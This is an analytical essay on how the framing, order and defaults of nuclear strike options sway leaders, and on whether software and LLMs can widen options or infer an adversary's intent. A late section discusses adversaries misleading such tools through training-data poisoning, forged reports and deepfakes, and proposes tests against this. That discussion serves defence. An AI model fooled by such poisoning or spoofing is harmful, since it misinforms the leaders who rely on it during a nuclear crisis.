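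Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0% when the smaller one was added. Some of that rise involves no error, since a person can consistently reject two million deaths and accept 100,000. The other half of the sample shows roughly how much of the rise this explains. Of those respondents, 31.6% chose the smaller strike when it was the only one offered, and 32.2% chose a nuclear strike when they later saw both. The two randomly assigned groups therefore differed by almost eight percentage points on an identical list, apparently because one had started from a worse option. One respondent in that group called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

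If a president rejects a large strike during a crisis and the planners return with a smaller one, the president will judge it against the plan just rejected. A page that shows the revised option should therefore also show the non-nuclear options again.

The published article rejects a decoy effect as the explanation for the jump to 40% when the smaller strike was added, although Scientific American had described the result that way before publication. In marketing, a decoy is an option that makes another look good by being plainly worse, like a medium popcorn that costs almost as much as the large. A fairer test of a decoy is the group that saw the smaller strike first and then had the two-million strike added, and total support there hardly changed. Of those who had chosen the smaller strike, 11.6% switched to the larger one and 9.3% went back to the ground war, some of them apparently shaken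 by seeing the two death tolls together.

People tend to favor options in the middle of a range. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) offered people two cameras, and they split evenly. When a third, more expensive camera was added, 57% chose the one that was now in the middle. Kissinger complained in his memoirs of officials who put the only real option in the middle, and joked that the classic version would offer nuclear war, present policy or surrender. When options run from mild to severe, the person compiling the list can change which one is in the middle by adding or dropping an extreme. Reviewers can check for this by removing the options at each end in turn and asking whether the original middle option still looks as sensible.

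None of these studies gives an ideal number of options. A list of two leaves out alternatives, but a president may not have time to read a list of ten.

### Whether holding fire is on the list

A president can always decline to order a strike, but the people presenting the options may not list that choice. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested whether leaving it out matters by giving some respondents three nuclear options and others the same three plus a choice not to launch. According to the abstract of a talk at Stanford's CISAC, *What Have Survey Experiments Taught Us About Decisions to Use Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), more people declined to launch when the list included that choice. Weiner told Scientific American that the additional people who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the lowest casualties. She concludes that they wanted a fourth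 option but lacked the presence of mind to ask for it.

That may be right, but people filling in a survey also learn to tick one of the boxes, and a president isn't filling in a survey. The public accounts don't give percentages either, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Weiner and the University of Hamburg's Moritz Kütt also built a more realistic test. In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, named after the card with the president's codes, a participant in a virtual-reality headset plays the president and learns that missiles are on the way. The participant has three retaliatory options and a few minutes to decide before the incoming missiles destroy American land-based missiles. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the research sessions ran from September to December 2021, and the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.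 An abstract for a seminar at the program describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that a real president may well fall short of the rational deliberation that American policy assumes.

Most participants chose an option from the menu and very few decided not to respond, Kütt said in a Guardian report reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. In a later interview with Riles, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Weiner said two-thirds launched, even though participants had warnings of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. A third is more than "very few", so the two accounts may cover different sessions. Participants also faced a deadline and a frightening alarm, so it is hard to say how much the menu influenced their choices. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited records of play and of the interviews afterwards in a public archive, for release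 that December, which may help clarify the menu's effect.

Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page and in the same format as the strike options, alongside non-nuclear responses and ways to de-escalate. They advocate abolishing nuclear weapons, but their proposal is compatible with the Institute for Defense Analyses study, which aimed to keep the ability to strike promptly. Chambers and colleagues say the conference should not pressure a president to decide, and they object to the usual diagram of the process, in which warning leads to options and options lead to a strike. In their version, staff go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and a strike is only one possible outcome.

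Waiting can also be a mistake. If the adversary is preparing more nuclear strikes and the president hesitates too long, the chance to prevent them may pass. So the entry for holding fire needs as much detail as the others, because a single line reading "wait" next to three worked-out plans looks like having no plan. It should cover what forces and diplomats would do meanwhile, the disadvantages of waiting, and when the president would have to decide again.

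### Order, defaults and recommendations

Ballot order has a small but persistent effect in elections. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) found that candidates in Ohio gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being listed first. Survey researchers have found that respondents tend to choose early entries from written lists and late ones from lists read aloud. A president who hears the options over a secure line and then reads them on a page could be influenced by both effects.

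Defaults have a far stronger effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. Defaults work partly because changing them takes effort and partly because people read them as advice from whoever set them.

Under American nuclear procedure, the default is that nothing happens unless the president gives an order. Software can create a second default by showing one option first, preselecting its tab, or putting its row in bold. If a program sorts options by its own score, the top row is a recommendation even if nobody labels it as one. A specification should require the software to always order options by a rule that staff can state, such as least to most destructive. Human advisers can put their recommendations on a second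 page with their names and reasons, so that the president knows whose advice it is and can question them.

### Probabilities and deaths

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, whose office wrote it, had a probability of about 65% in mind. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence agencies now have a standard scale on which "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. The scale helps only if its terms reach the leader unchanged. An LLM that replaces "unlikely" with "a remote chance" to avoid repetition changes the estimate, so the tool should keep the scale's terms fixed and print the range beside them.

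In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts the common objection that numbers make leaders reckless by sounding too certain. But putting their own estimates into numbers made people more overconfident, which is a reason to worry about the analyst or model that supplies the number.

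The estimated chance of success can decide which option people prefer. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans whether to destroy a suspected al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had the same chance of success, about a fifth preferred nuclear weapons. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance and the conventional one 45%, about half did. For an untried operation, this estimate may be one of the least reliable figures a leader sees.

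In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain programme. When another 155 people read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 certain to die under the first, only 22% chose it. People gamble more readily when outcomes are described as losses. In a crisis, either striking or waiting might be the gamble, so this wording can push a leader toward either.

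*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports two effects of this kind. Respondents favored a nuclear strike more when it cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although it saved 8,000 lives in both cases. About 14% chose the strike when the story mentioned no American deaths, compared with more than 20% when it projected 100. The versions without American deaths also stressed public opposition to the war and ran five weeks later, which may explain part of the difference. Multiplying the Iranian deaths by twenty made little difference until American losses reached 8,000, so giving both sides' deaths equal space will not make readers weigh them equally.

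### From the public to a president

Survey respondents have no advisers, no responsibility for the result, and nobody to ask for another option, so their answers are not a forecast of what a president would do. Even public support varies between surveys. In Sagan and Valentino's 2015 survey, 56% backed the 100,000-death strike with 20,000 American lives at stake. In the 2024 survey, support reached only 50% with 40,000 at stake.

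People with experience appear more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys suggest. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of wargames that officials and other strategic elites played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players generally refrained from using nuclear weapons.

Leaders who are reluctant to use nuclear weapons can still be influenced by how their options are presented. Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share choosing radiation was 18% when the figures gave chances of survival and 44% when they gave chances of death, and the wording affected doctors no less than patients. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians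 and American and British government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary when the public supported it. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command and one of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, told Scientific American that merely listing different options can raise the chance of nuclear use.

The direction of these effects therefore probably carries over to officials better than the percentages do. But a country has one president at a time, and individuals can differ greatly from the average, so a layout that barely affects one president might sway the next. In the 2024 survey, respondents with the most punitive views on domestic matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive views.

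### One decision in two layouts

In the earlier invented case, an adversary has exploded a nuclear weapon over open sea, and the president wants a response that doesn't start a general war. Suppose staff have three options: a conventional strike on the airfield the weapon came from, a nuclear strike on the same airfield, or no strike for now, with a public warning and a new decision in 12 hours. They estimate that the conventional strike would lead to about 100 American deaths. The nuclear strike would lead to none, but it would kill 2,000 of the 20,000 people living nearby and carry a 40% chance of a nuclear reply.

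| Item | Layout A | Layout B | Nearest measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | Footnote: "The president may also defer" | A column as wide as the others | More people decline to launch when the list says they can (Weiner) |
| Recommendation | Nuclear strike shaded and marked "recommended" | None | 42% or 82% agree to donate organs, depending on the default (Johnson and Goldstein) |
| People near the airfield, nuclear strike | "18,000 of 20,000 survive" | "2,000 of 20,000 die" | Surgery falls from 82% to 56% when figures give deaths (McNeil and colleagues) |
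| American losses, conventional strike | "100 dead" | "Light" | Nuclear support above 20% with 100 projected deaths, about 14% with none mentioned (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*) |
| Nuclear reply | "Unlikely" | "40%" | Professionals back risky action less when they read numbers (Friedman and colleagues) |

Staff could defend every entry in both layouts, yet each difference between them would tend to push a reader of A towards the nuclear strike and a reader of B away from it. B isn't fully candid either, since it uses an adjective instead of giving the estimate of American deaths. The effects can't be added together, because they come from different decisions and nobody has tested this combination. A president who had already ruled out nuclear use would probably not be swayed by any of them.

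A fairer page would show the numbers of both dead and survivors, the probability word with its range, and the expected losses on each side for every option, including no strike. Designers can then test it during an exercise by randomly assigning similar officials to see A, B or the new page. If choices differ much between the groups, the layout explains the difference. A wargame would be a harder test than a questionnaire. Reddie and Goldblum, in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used both to study whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use change the threshold for going nuclear, and layout testers could do the same.

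Chambers and colleagues recommended better displays for presidents and reported that a decision-support tool was already in development. They gave hurricane models as an example of the help available in other emergencies. Hurricane maps are a mixed precedent, though, because many people think the widening cone shows the size of the storm rather than uncertainty about the path of its centre.

### Whether a machine would widen the list

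One hope is that software could supply what frightened or hurried people forget. A program can check every draft page for a non-nuclear response and an entry for holding fire, and block any page that lacks either. It can print each outcome in both wordings without taking up staff time. An LLM could also draft the strongest argument against the leading option, which a junior officer may be reluctant to do.

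Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes an algorithm that looks for evidence that an alert is false and presents it as a case for restraint. The algorithm is modelled on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a satellite warning of incoming American missiles, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five. Sankaran would train it on past false alarms, but there have been few, and they had different causes. The two that Chambers and colleagues describe came from a test scenario loaded into the warning system in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980. An algorithm that had learned to recognise both might miss a false alarm with a different cause. Listing "pause and verify" as an option would serve some of the same purpose without relying on such an algorithm.

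Durkalec and colleagues expect nuclear decisions to keep relying partly on operations planned in advance, because crews, aircraft and tankers need preparation. In the pessimistic case, a program that draws on those plans will have detailed descriptions of strikes and almost none of restraint, so its ten suggestions could all be strikes. Human staffs are biased too, but the State Department and the Pentagon tend to have different biases and argue about them. If both used the same model, the president could hear less of that argument.

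Much would then depend on who cuts the long list to a short one. A program that drafts 300 options and shows three has narrowed the choice far more than an officer who thought of only four. It is probably safest for officials to decide in peacetime which kinds of option every page must contain, and for the program to write options of each kind without being able to drop any kind. A buyer can test how much this rule is needed by running the tool without the rule on old exercises and counting how many of the final pages include a developed option that involves no strike. Doing the same count on pages that human staff wrote for those exercises would show whether the tool or the staff narrows the list more.

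## Inferring what an adversary intends

The right option depends on what the adversary intends. Holding fire for 12 hours is sensible if the adversary is frightened but reckless if it is about to strike. Intent inference means estimating a person's or state's goals or plans from their words and actions, and governments struggled with it long before anyone offered them software. In early 1984, according to talking points that the National Security Archive quotes, Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were just making propaganda. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos but could not show whether the fear was real.

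### Why intentions are harder to estimate than capabilities

An adversary's intentions are harder to assess than its missile silos, which stay in place after analysts count them. Intentions exist only in the heads of a few people, who may not have decided what to do, and they can change faster than an estimate can reach the people who need it. In October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, but by the 28th he had agreed to remove them, so even a perfect account of his intentions in the middle of the month would have been wrong before the end of it.

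Governments also have reasons to mislead one another. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon pointed out that a state can get better terms if its opponent overestimates its willingness to fight. A state planning a surprise attack, however, wants to look calm. Since a resolute state and a bluffing one would issue the same threat, the listener learns little from the threat alone.

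Observers look for behaviour that is hard to fake, which Robert Jervis called "indices" in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Dispersing missile launchers is expensive and risky, so it seems more informative than a speech. But dispersal is consistent with several motives, and observers tend to pick the one that fits what they already believe. Jervis documented this habit in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

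Leaders and intelligence agencies use different evidence to judge an adversary's intentions. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with the Carter and Reagan administrations' judgements of the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on their own impressions, especially from meeting their opponents, while the agencies relied on the adversary's armaments. Software could make both habits worse, because most of the data that a program can count concerns armaments, and talking to an LLM that imitates a foreign leader feels like meeting that leader.

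### Counting warning signs

The oldest formal method is a list of indicators, events that analysts would expect to see before an attack. Each indicator has a weight, and a program adds up the weights of those present. Cancelled leave might score 2, leaders moving to bunkers 5, and warheads leaving storage 8, with an alert issued when the total reaches 10. Anyone can inspect such a list, which is a great advantage, but people choose the indicators and weights, usually without having seen the event they are trying to predict.

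The Soviet Union collected indicators on a large scale. In 1981, its intelligence services went on alert to look for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, under a programme called RYAN (CIA, 1997). Oleg Gordievsky, an officer of the KGB (the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service) secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions that Moscow sent to its officers in London. They had to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings and watch the price paid to blood donors. Britain doesn't pay blood donors, so that price could never have changed. Gordievsky also said that officers reported alarming signs they didn't believe in themselves, because Moscow had asked for them.

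An analyst working from a list can also mistake the adversary's reactions for its plans. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified review, found that American officials had been unable to match their own side's secret military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In related drills, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. An analyst who saw the alert without knowing about the dummy warheads would have missed part of what the Soviet Union may have been reacting to.

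A warning tool needs a log of its own side's exercises, patrols and alerts. Its operators may find that log harder to get than intelligence about the adversary.

### The KGB's computer model

The Board reports that the KGB also had a computer model, which it called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Military and economic specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s, and it went into operation in 1979. The KGB had reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model.

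The database held 40,000 weighted items. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves. The items reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War.

The program used all this to calculate one number, the Soviet Union's combined power on a scale where the United States was set at 100. The KGB's experts believed the country would be safe from an American first strike at 60 and would have preferred 70. The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45, and the experts regarded 40 as critical. Below that, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The next passage is partly blacked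 out, but the readable part includes the statement that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score dropping below 40.

The Board did not know how much the scores influenced the Politburo. It saw no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results. But almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a model presented as scientific especially appealed to them.

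The model's measurements could all have been correct. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet plans required. The mistake was to infer danger from weakness. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the program calculated how close the United States was to that point. No score could show that the United States was far stronger and had no wish to attack. That combination was plausible, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it against Moscow. Because the score compared the two economies as well as the two arsenals, bad years for Soviet industry could push it towards 40 even if Washington did nothing.

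Buyers can test whether a tool mistakes capability for intent by running it on a friendly state. British and French submarines could do terrible damage to the United States, so a tool that measures only capability will probably rate Britain and France as threats. Buyers should also ask what evidence would lower an adversary's score. If only a smaller arsenal would lower it, the tool is measuring the balance of power rather than intent.

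Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The CIA history concludes that those who saw real fear were closer to the truth than those who saw disinformation. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that later accounts greatly exaggerated the danger around Able Archer. The model is flawed either way, but how much the flaw mattered historically depends on who is right.

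### Updating on evidence

Bayesian updating is a more disciplined way to use an indicator. Analysts start with a prior, the probability they would assign to an event before seeing the indicator. Ideally, they take it from the base rate, which is how often such events occur overall. They then adjust the prior according to how much more often the indicator appears when the event is real than when it isn't.

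Suppose an adversary is preparing a nuclear attack on 1 day in 1,000, and an indicator, such as launchers leaving their garrisons, appears on 90% of those days and on 5% of other days. Over 100,000 days, the indicator would appear on 90 of the 100 days of preparation and on about 4,995 of the 99,900 other days. So when analysts see it, the chance that the adversary is preparing an attack is 90 out of 5,085, or about 1.8%. Many people would guess something near 90%, because they confuse this chance with how often the indicator appears during preparations.

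A second indicator with the same two rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Both would appear on 81 of the days of real preparation and about 250 of the ordinary days, which raises the chance that the preparations are real to about 24%. But two reports often have a common origin, as when two agencies describe the same satellite image. Suppose that the second report follows the first on 98% of days when the preparations are real and on 90% of days when they aren't. The second report would raise the chance only from 1.8% to 1.9%.

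| Prior | One indicator | Two independent indicators | Two reports from one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% | 17% |

The choice of prior matters as much as the evidence, and nobody knows which prior is right. No state has used nuclear weapons in a conflict since the Second World War (RSIS 2025). Even if every year carried the same independent risk, 81 years without an attack would be consistent with any annual risk from near zero to about 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tool that prints a single probability hides this uncertainty, so it should print the result for several priors, as the table does, and name the person who chose them.

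The 5% rate is also less reliable in a crisis, because it comes from ordinary days. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the gap between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for such tools. In a crisis, a frightened adversary disperses its launchers whether or not it plans to attack. If the prior rises to 1 in 100 but the indicator now appears on 40% of days without real preparations, the chance of real preparations when it appears is 2.2%. A program still using the 5% rate would report 15%.

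Base rates also help in reading vendors' claims. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that one product from Rhombus Power, which has a US Air Force contract for decision-making software, made approximately 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. Nobody can judge whether that 78% accuracy is impressive without knowing what the predictions were about. In the example above, a program that answered "no attack preparations today" every day would be right 99.9% of the time and would miss every attack. A program that was right on 78% of days with attack preparations and 78% of days without them would do worse than the single indicator, since its alarms would be correct about 0.4% of the time.

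The company's better argument comes from a confrontation between India and Pakistan, which its officials say they helped to calm by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear escalation but wasn't. This is the company's own account of its success, but recognising routine activity is a more promising task for machine learning because there are plenty of examples to learn from.

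### Reasoning back from actions to goals

Indicator lists and Bayesian updating largely treat an adversary's actions as signals, without modeling the goals behind them. Plan recognition assumes that the adversary has a goal and infers which goal would make its actions sensible. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner (2010) described an influential way to do this with ordinary planning software. For each possible goal, the program finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed action and the most efficient plan that leaves it out. If the plan without the action is more efficient, the action is evidence against that goal.

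In one version of the method, the chance of seeing the action under a given goal is 1/(1 + e^D), where D measures how much worse a plan for reaching that goal is with the action than without it. Suppose launchers drive out of their base in daylight just as a satellite passes overhead, and analysts consider three goals equally likely: attacking, hiding the launchers and sending a signal. For a state that wants to attack or hide, moving in daylight gives away the launchers' location, so the analysts set D at 3 and the chance of seeing a daylight move at about 5%. A state that wants to send a signal needs an audience, so they set D at −3 and the chance at about 95%. The program then calculates a 91% chance that the move is a signal.

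That answer depends on the analysts' guess about how much the adversary values secrecy. They may base the guess on what their own government would do, an error that intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. The answer also assumes that the adversary doesn't know how the analysts reason. An attacker who did know might drive out in daylight to mislead them. If this advantage made a daylight move as attractive to an attacker as a night move, the chance that it was a signal would fall to 64%.

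An adversary's true goal may not be on the list of goals a program chooses from. In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping to worry Moscow into helping end the Vietnam War. A Soviet program choosing among attack, defence and exercise could not have chosen the right answer. Designers should include "none of these" as an option and check how often the program chooses it in past cases with surprising motives.

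### Programs that play a leader

An LLM can produce a more vivid account of an adversary by role-playing as its leader. Developers would typically give the model a profile of the leader, let it search the leader's speeches and interviews, and instruct it to answer in character. Analysts can then ask how the leader would react to a blockade, for example, and ask follow-up questions.

The Central Intelligence Agency developed a chatbot over two years that lets analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers, according to a New York Times report carried by The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The tool supplements the traditional work of profiling leaders from intelligence and public information. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* notes that the agency wanted the public to know about the project. The agency's chief technology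 officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised the tool as an example of software that the agency could deploy quickly and cheaply. He did not claim in that remark that it predicts what leaders do, and the agency does not seem to have published any accuracy figures.

The main weakness is the source material. Fearon would expect misrepresentation in a leader's speeches, and records of secret deliberations are scarce or missing. The model may therefore accurately imitate the leader's public image. It may also be too consistent, because a model tends to repeat the attitudes most common in its sources, while the leader may be tired, badly informed or changing course.

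Americans made a similar mistake in September 1962, when an intelligence estimate judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, largely because it had never done anything like it. The missiles were already on their way. Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the estimate, later argued that it was Khrushchev who had misjudged the situation. He had a point, but a model built to simulate Khrushchev from his record would probably have made the same wrong prediction.

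More background material may also increase confidence without improving accuracy. Stuart Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, including clinical psychologists, a real patient's case history in four instalments and asked them 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have scored 20%. Analysts questioning a virtual president are in a similar position, except that the model can keep generating new material indefinitely.

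A fair test would compare the simulated leader's answers with decisions the real leader made after the model's training data ended, because that data includes the outcomes of earlier crises. For each decision, testers should list the possible choices in advance, run the simulation perhaps 50 times, and record how often it makes each choice. They should then repeat the exercise with the leader's name and profile removed. If the answers hardly change, the profile contributes little to the simulation's predictions.

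No published study seems to have tested whether machine learning can infer a real leader's intentions in a nuclear crisis. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, models predicted their opponents' moves, but those opponents were also models, so the results are weak evidence that a model could predict what a human would do.

### Asking an LLM for a forecast

An LLM can also estimate a probability directly instead of playing a role. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for relevant news, wrote several reasoned forecasts for each question and averaged them. They measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Their system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149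 for the combined forecasts of people on prediction platforms.

Newer models have narrowed the gap with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models on questions that have not yet been resolved, so they cannot have read the answers. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081, where lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up around late 2026, so they may already have overtaken superforecasters.

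Those scores come from questions that resolve often enough to grade. For very rare events, the Brier score barely distinguishes a skilled forecaster from one who always dismisses the risk. If an event happens once in 1,000 times, always forecasting 0% scores 0.001000, and always forecasting the correct 0.1% scores 0.000999. A model could therefore rank first on questions about elections and interest rates without showing that it can tell a 1-in-1,000 risk of nuclear use from a 1-in-100 one.

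Testers can learn more about a tool from its predictions of the decisions that come before nuclear use, such as whether a government will recall reservists, close its airspace or accept a proposal for talks within a week. These decisions happen often enough to measure calibration, which is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events it gives a 20% probability should happen.

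Machine learning tools for inferring intentions should be compared with a government's own analysts, who may be better than their reputation suggests. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that they were well calibrated and that their main fault was underconfidence.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI is more valuable for mapping the routes a crisis could take than for predicting who will use nuclear weapons. This is sensible because an analyst can judge whether a suggested route is plausible and new, but has almost nothing to check in a bare probability of nuclear use. A route that appears repeatedly can still start to feel likely, so staff shouldn't treat how often a program generates an outcome as the probability that it will happen.

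### An adversary who wants to mislead the tool

All these methods become less accurate if the adversary knows what the tool looks for. In the earlier example, an adversary that hid half of its real preparations would reduce the indicator's detection rate from 90% to 45%. If it also held so many exercises that the indicator appeared on 20% of ordinary days, the chance that an appearance reflected real preparations would fall from 1.8% to about 0.2%. Egypt did something similar in 1973, repeatedly mobilising and standing down its forces before attacking Israel in October under cover of an exercise. A program that kept learning from recent data would have lowered its estimate of the risk after each false alarm.

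LLMs make another kind of deception easier. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* notes that they can automatically generate huge amounts of new text. One invented rumour can become a thousand differently worded posts, which a poorly designed program would count as independent reports, using the third column of the table when it should use the fourth. The article also covers true but misleading material, which fact-checkers would not remove.

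Fabricated recordings are the most familiar worry. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, warns that America's nuclear warning systems aren't ready for AI. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises her fear as a combination of automated early warning and convincing fake video, images or audio at a critical moment. She writes in Foreign Affairs that humans must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent both hallucination and spoofing. These faults need different remedies because staff can catch a hallucination, which the model invents, by checking whether the claim has a source, but spoofing plants a false source that would pass that check.

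Somebody has already used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute also reports that AI-generated half-truths circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Irregular Warfare Center says that synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media. That would be the clearest case so far of a forged nuclear signal, but a second source needs to confirm it before it is used as evidence.

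A state can also tamper with a tool's training data. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who contributed to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), lists this kind of poisoning as one way a program could contribute to a mistaken decision to use force. She recommends contracts that let the defence ministry see the data sets, the training process and the system's limits. Without that access, a government can test what a tool does but cannot check whether someone tampered with its training data.

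Some falsehoods are useful evidence of intent. In the autumn of 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Vladimir Putin promoted the false allegation to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops were withdrawing across the Dnipro. A tool that treated the allegation as true would have misjudged Ukraine's intentions, but deleting it as false would have discarded a possible sign of what Russia was considering. Analysts should keep such a claim in the record, mark it as false, and ask why the government made it then.

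In exercises, testers can plant a forged report to see how far it moves the tool's estimate of the chance of attack and whether anyone notices the forgery. They can also rerun the tool with each source removed in turn. If removing one source cuts the estimate from 24% to 2%, the leader should know that the estimate depends on that source, and staff should confirm its information by another route before anyone acts.

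### Understanding an opponent's fear

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler (2024) make the most hopeful case for these tools in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*. They want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that an adversary is acting out of fear, and recognising that their own actions may have caused that fear. In their summary for Erskine, they argue that AI could help by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they also see value in an unemotional perspective that helps to decipher multiple motives.

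Their evidence consists of thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer. Able Archer is a good choice because American analysts had signs of Soviet fear and explained them away. In two national estimates, in May and August 1984, they wrote that they "believe strongly that Soviet actions are not inspired by" a genuine danger of conflict. The Board later found that the evidence at the time did not support such a categorical conclusion, and that the president had received assessments that understated the risk.

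The analysts had some excuse. According to another CIA account, their information about the Soviet alert was fragmentary and came mainly from British intelligence, which concealed that Gordievsky was its source, so they could not assess his reliability themselves. They were right to be careful about a single source, but their estimates were very certain when those doubts were a reason to be less so. An LLM instructed to write the strongest case that Moscow was afraid could have given Reagan the missing interpretation without needing any special insight into Soviet thinking.

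One objection to using an LLM to infer an adversary's intentions is that a fluent account of someone's motives is convincing whether or not it is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimates were 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion made the suspension seem more likely by supplying a motive for it, and an LLM can generate as many such motives as a user asks for.

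*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) applies this worry to nuclear crises. It argues that generated scenarios can make ambiguous behaviour look certainly hostile, and that each side's precautions may then confirm the other's fears. Its example is Iran's 2025 retaliation against an American base in Qatar, which Iran calibrated to avoid casualties. The article contends that human analysts recognised the restraint, while a generative system might have classed the attack simply as aggression. That is possible, but the article doesn't report testing a model on the case, and its longer scenarios are fictional. Neither side of this debate has yet run an experiment with real advisers.

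An LLM asked to explain an adversary's moves as defensive will do so whether the adversary is frightened or aggressive, so it can make an aggressor look like a frightened state. British leaders in the 1930s had sympathetic but mistaken explanations of what Hitler wanted. Holmes and Wheeler themselves warn against relying so heavily on AI that it depersonalises diplomacy, and they regard face-to-face contact as irreplaceable for building trust. A program might help a president suspect that an adversary is afraid, but the president still has to find out whether that is true and, if it is, act to reduce the fear.

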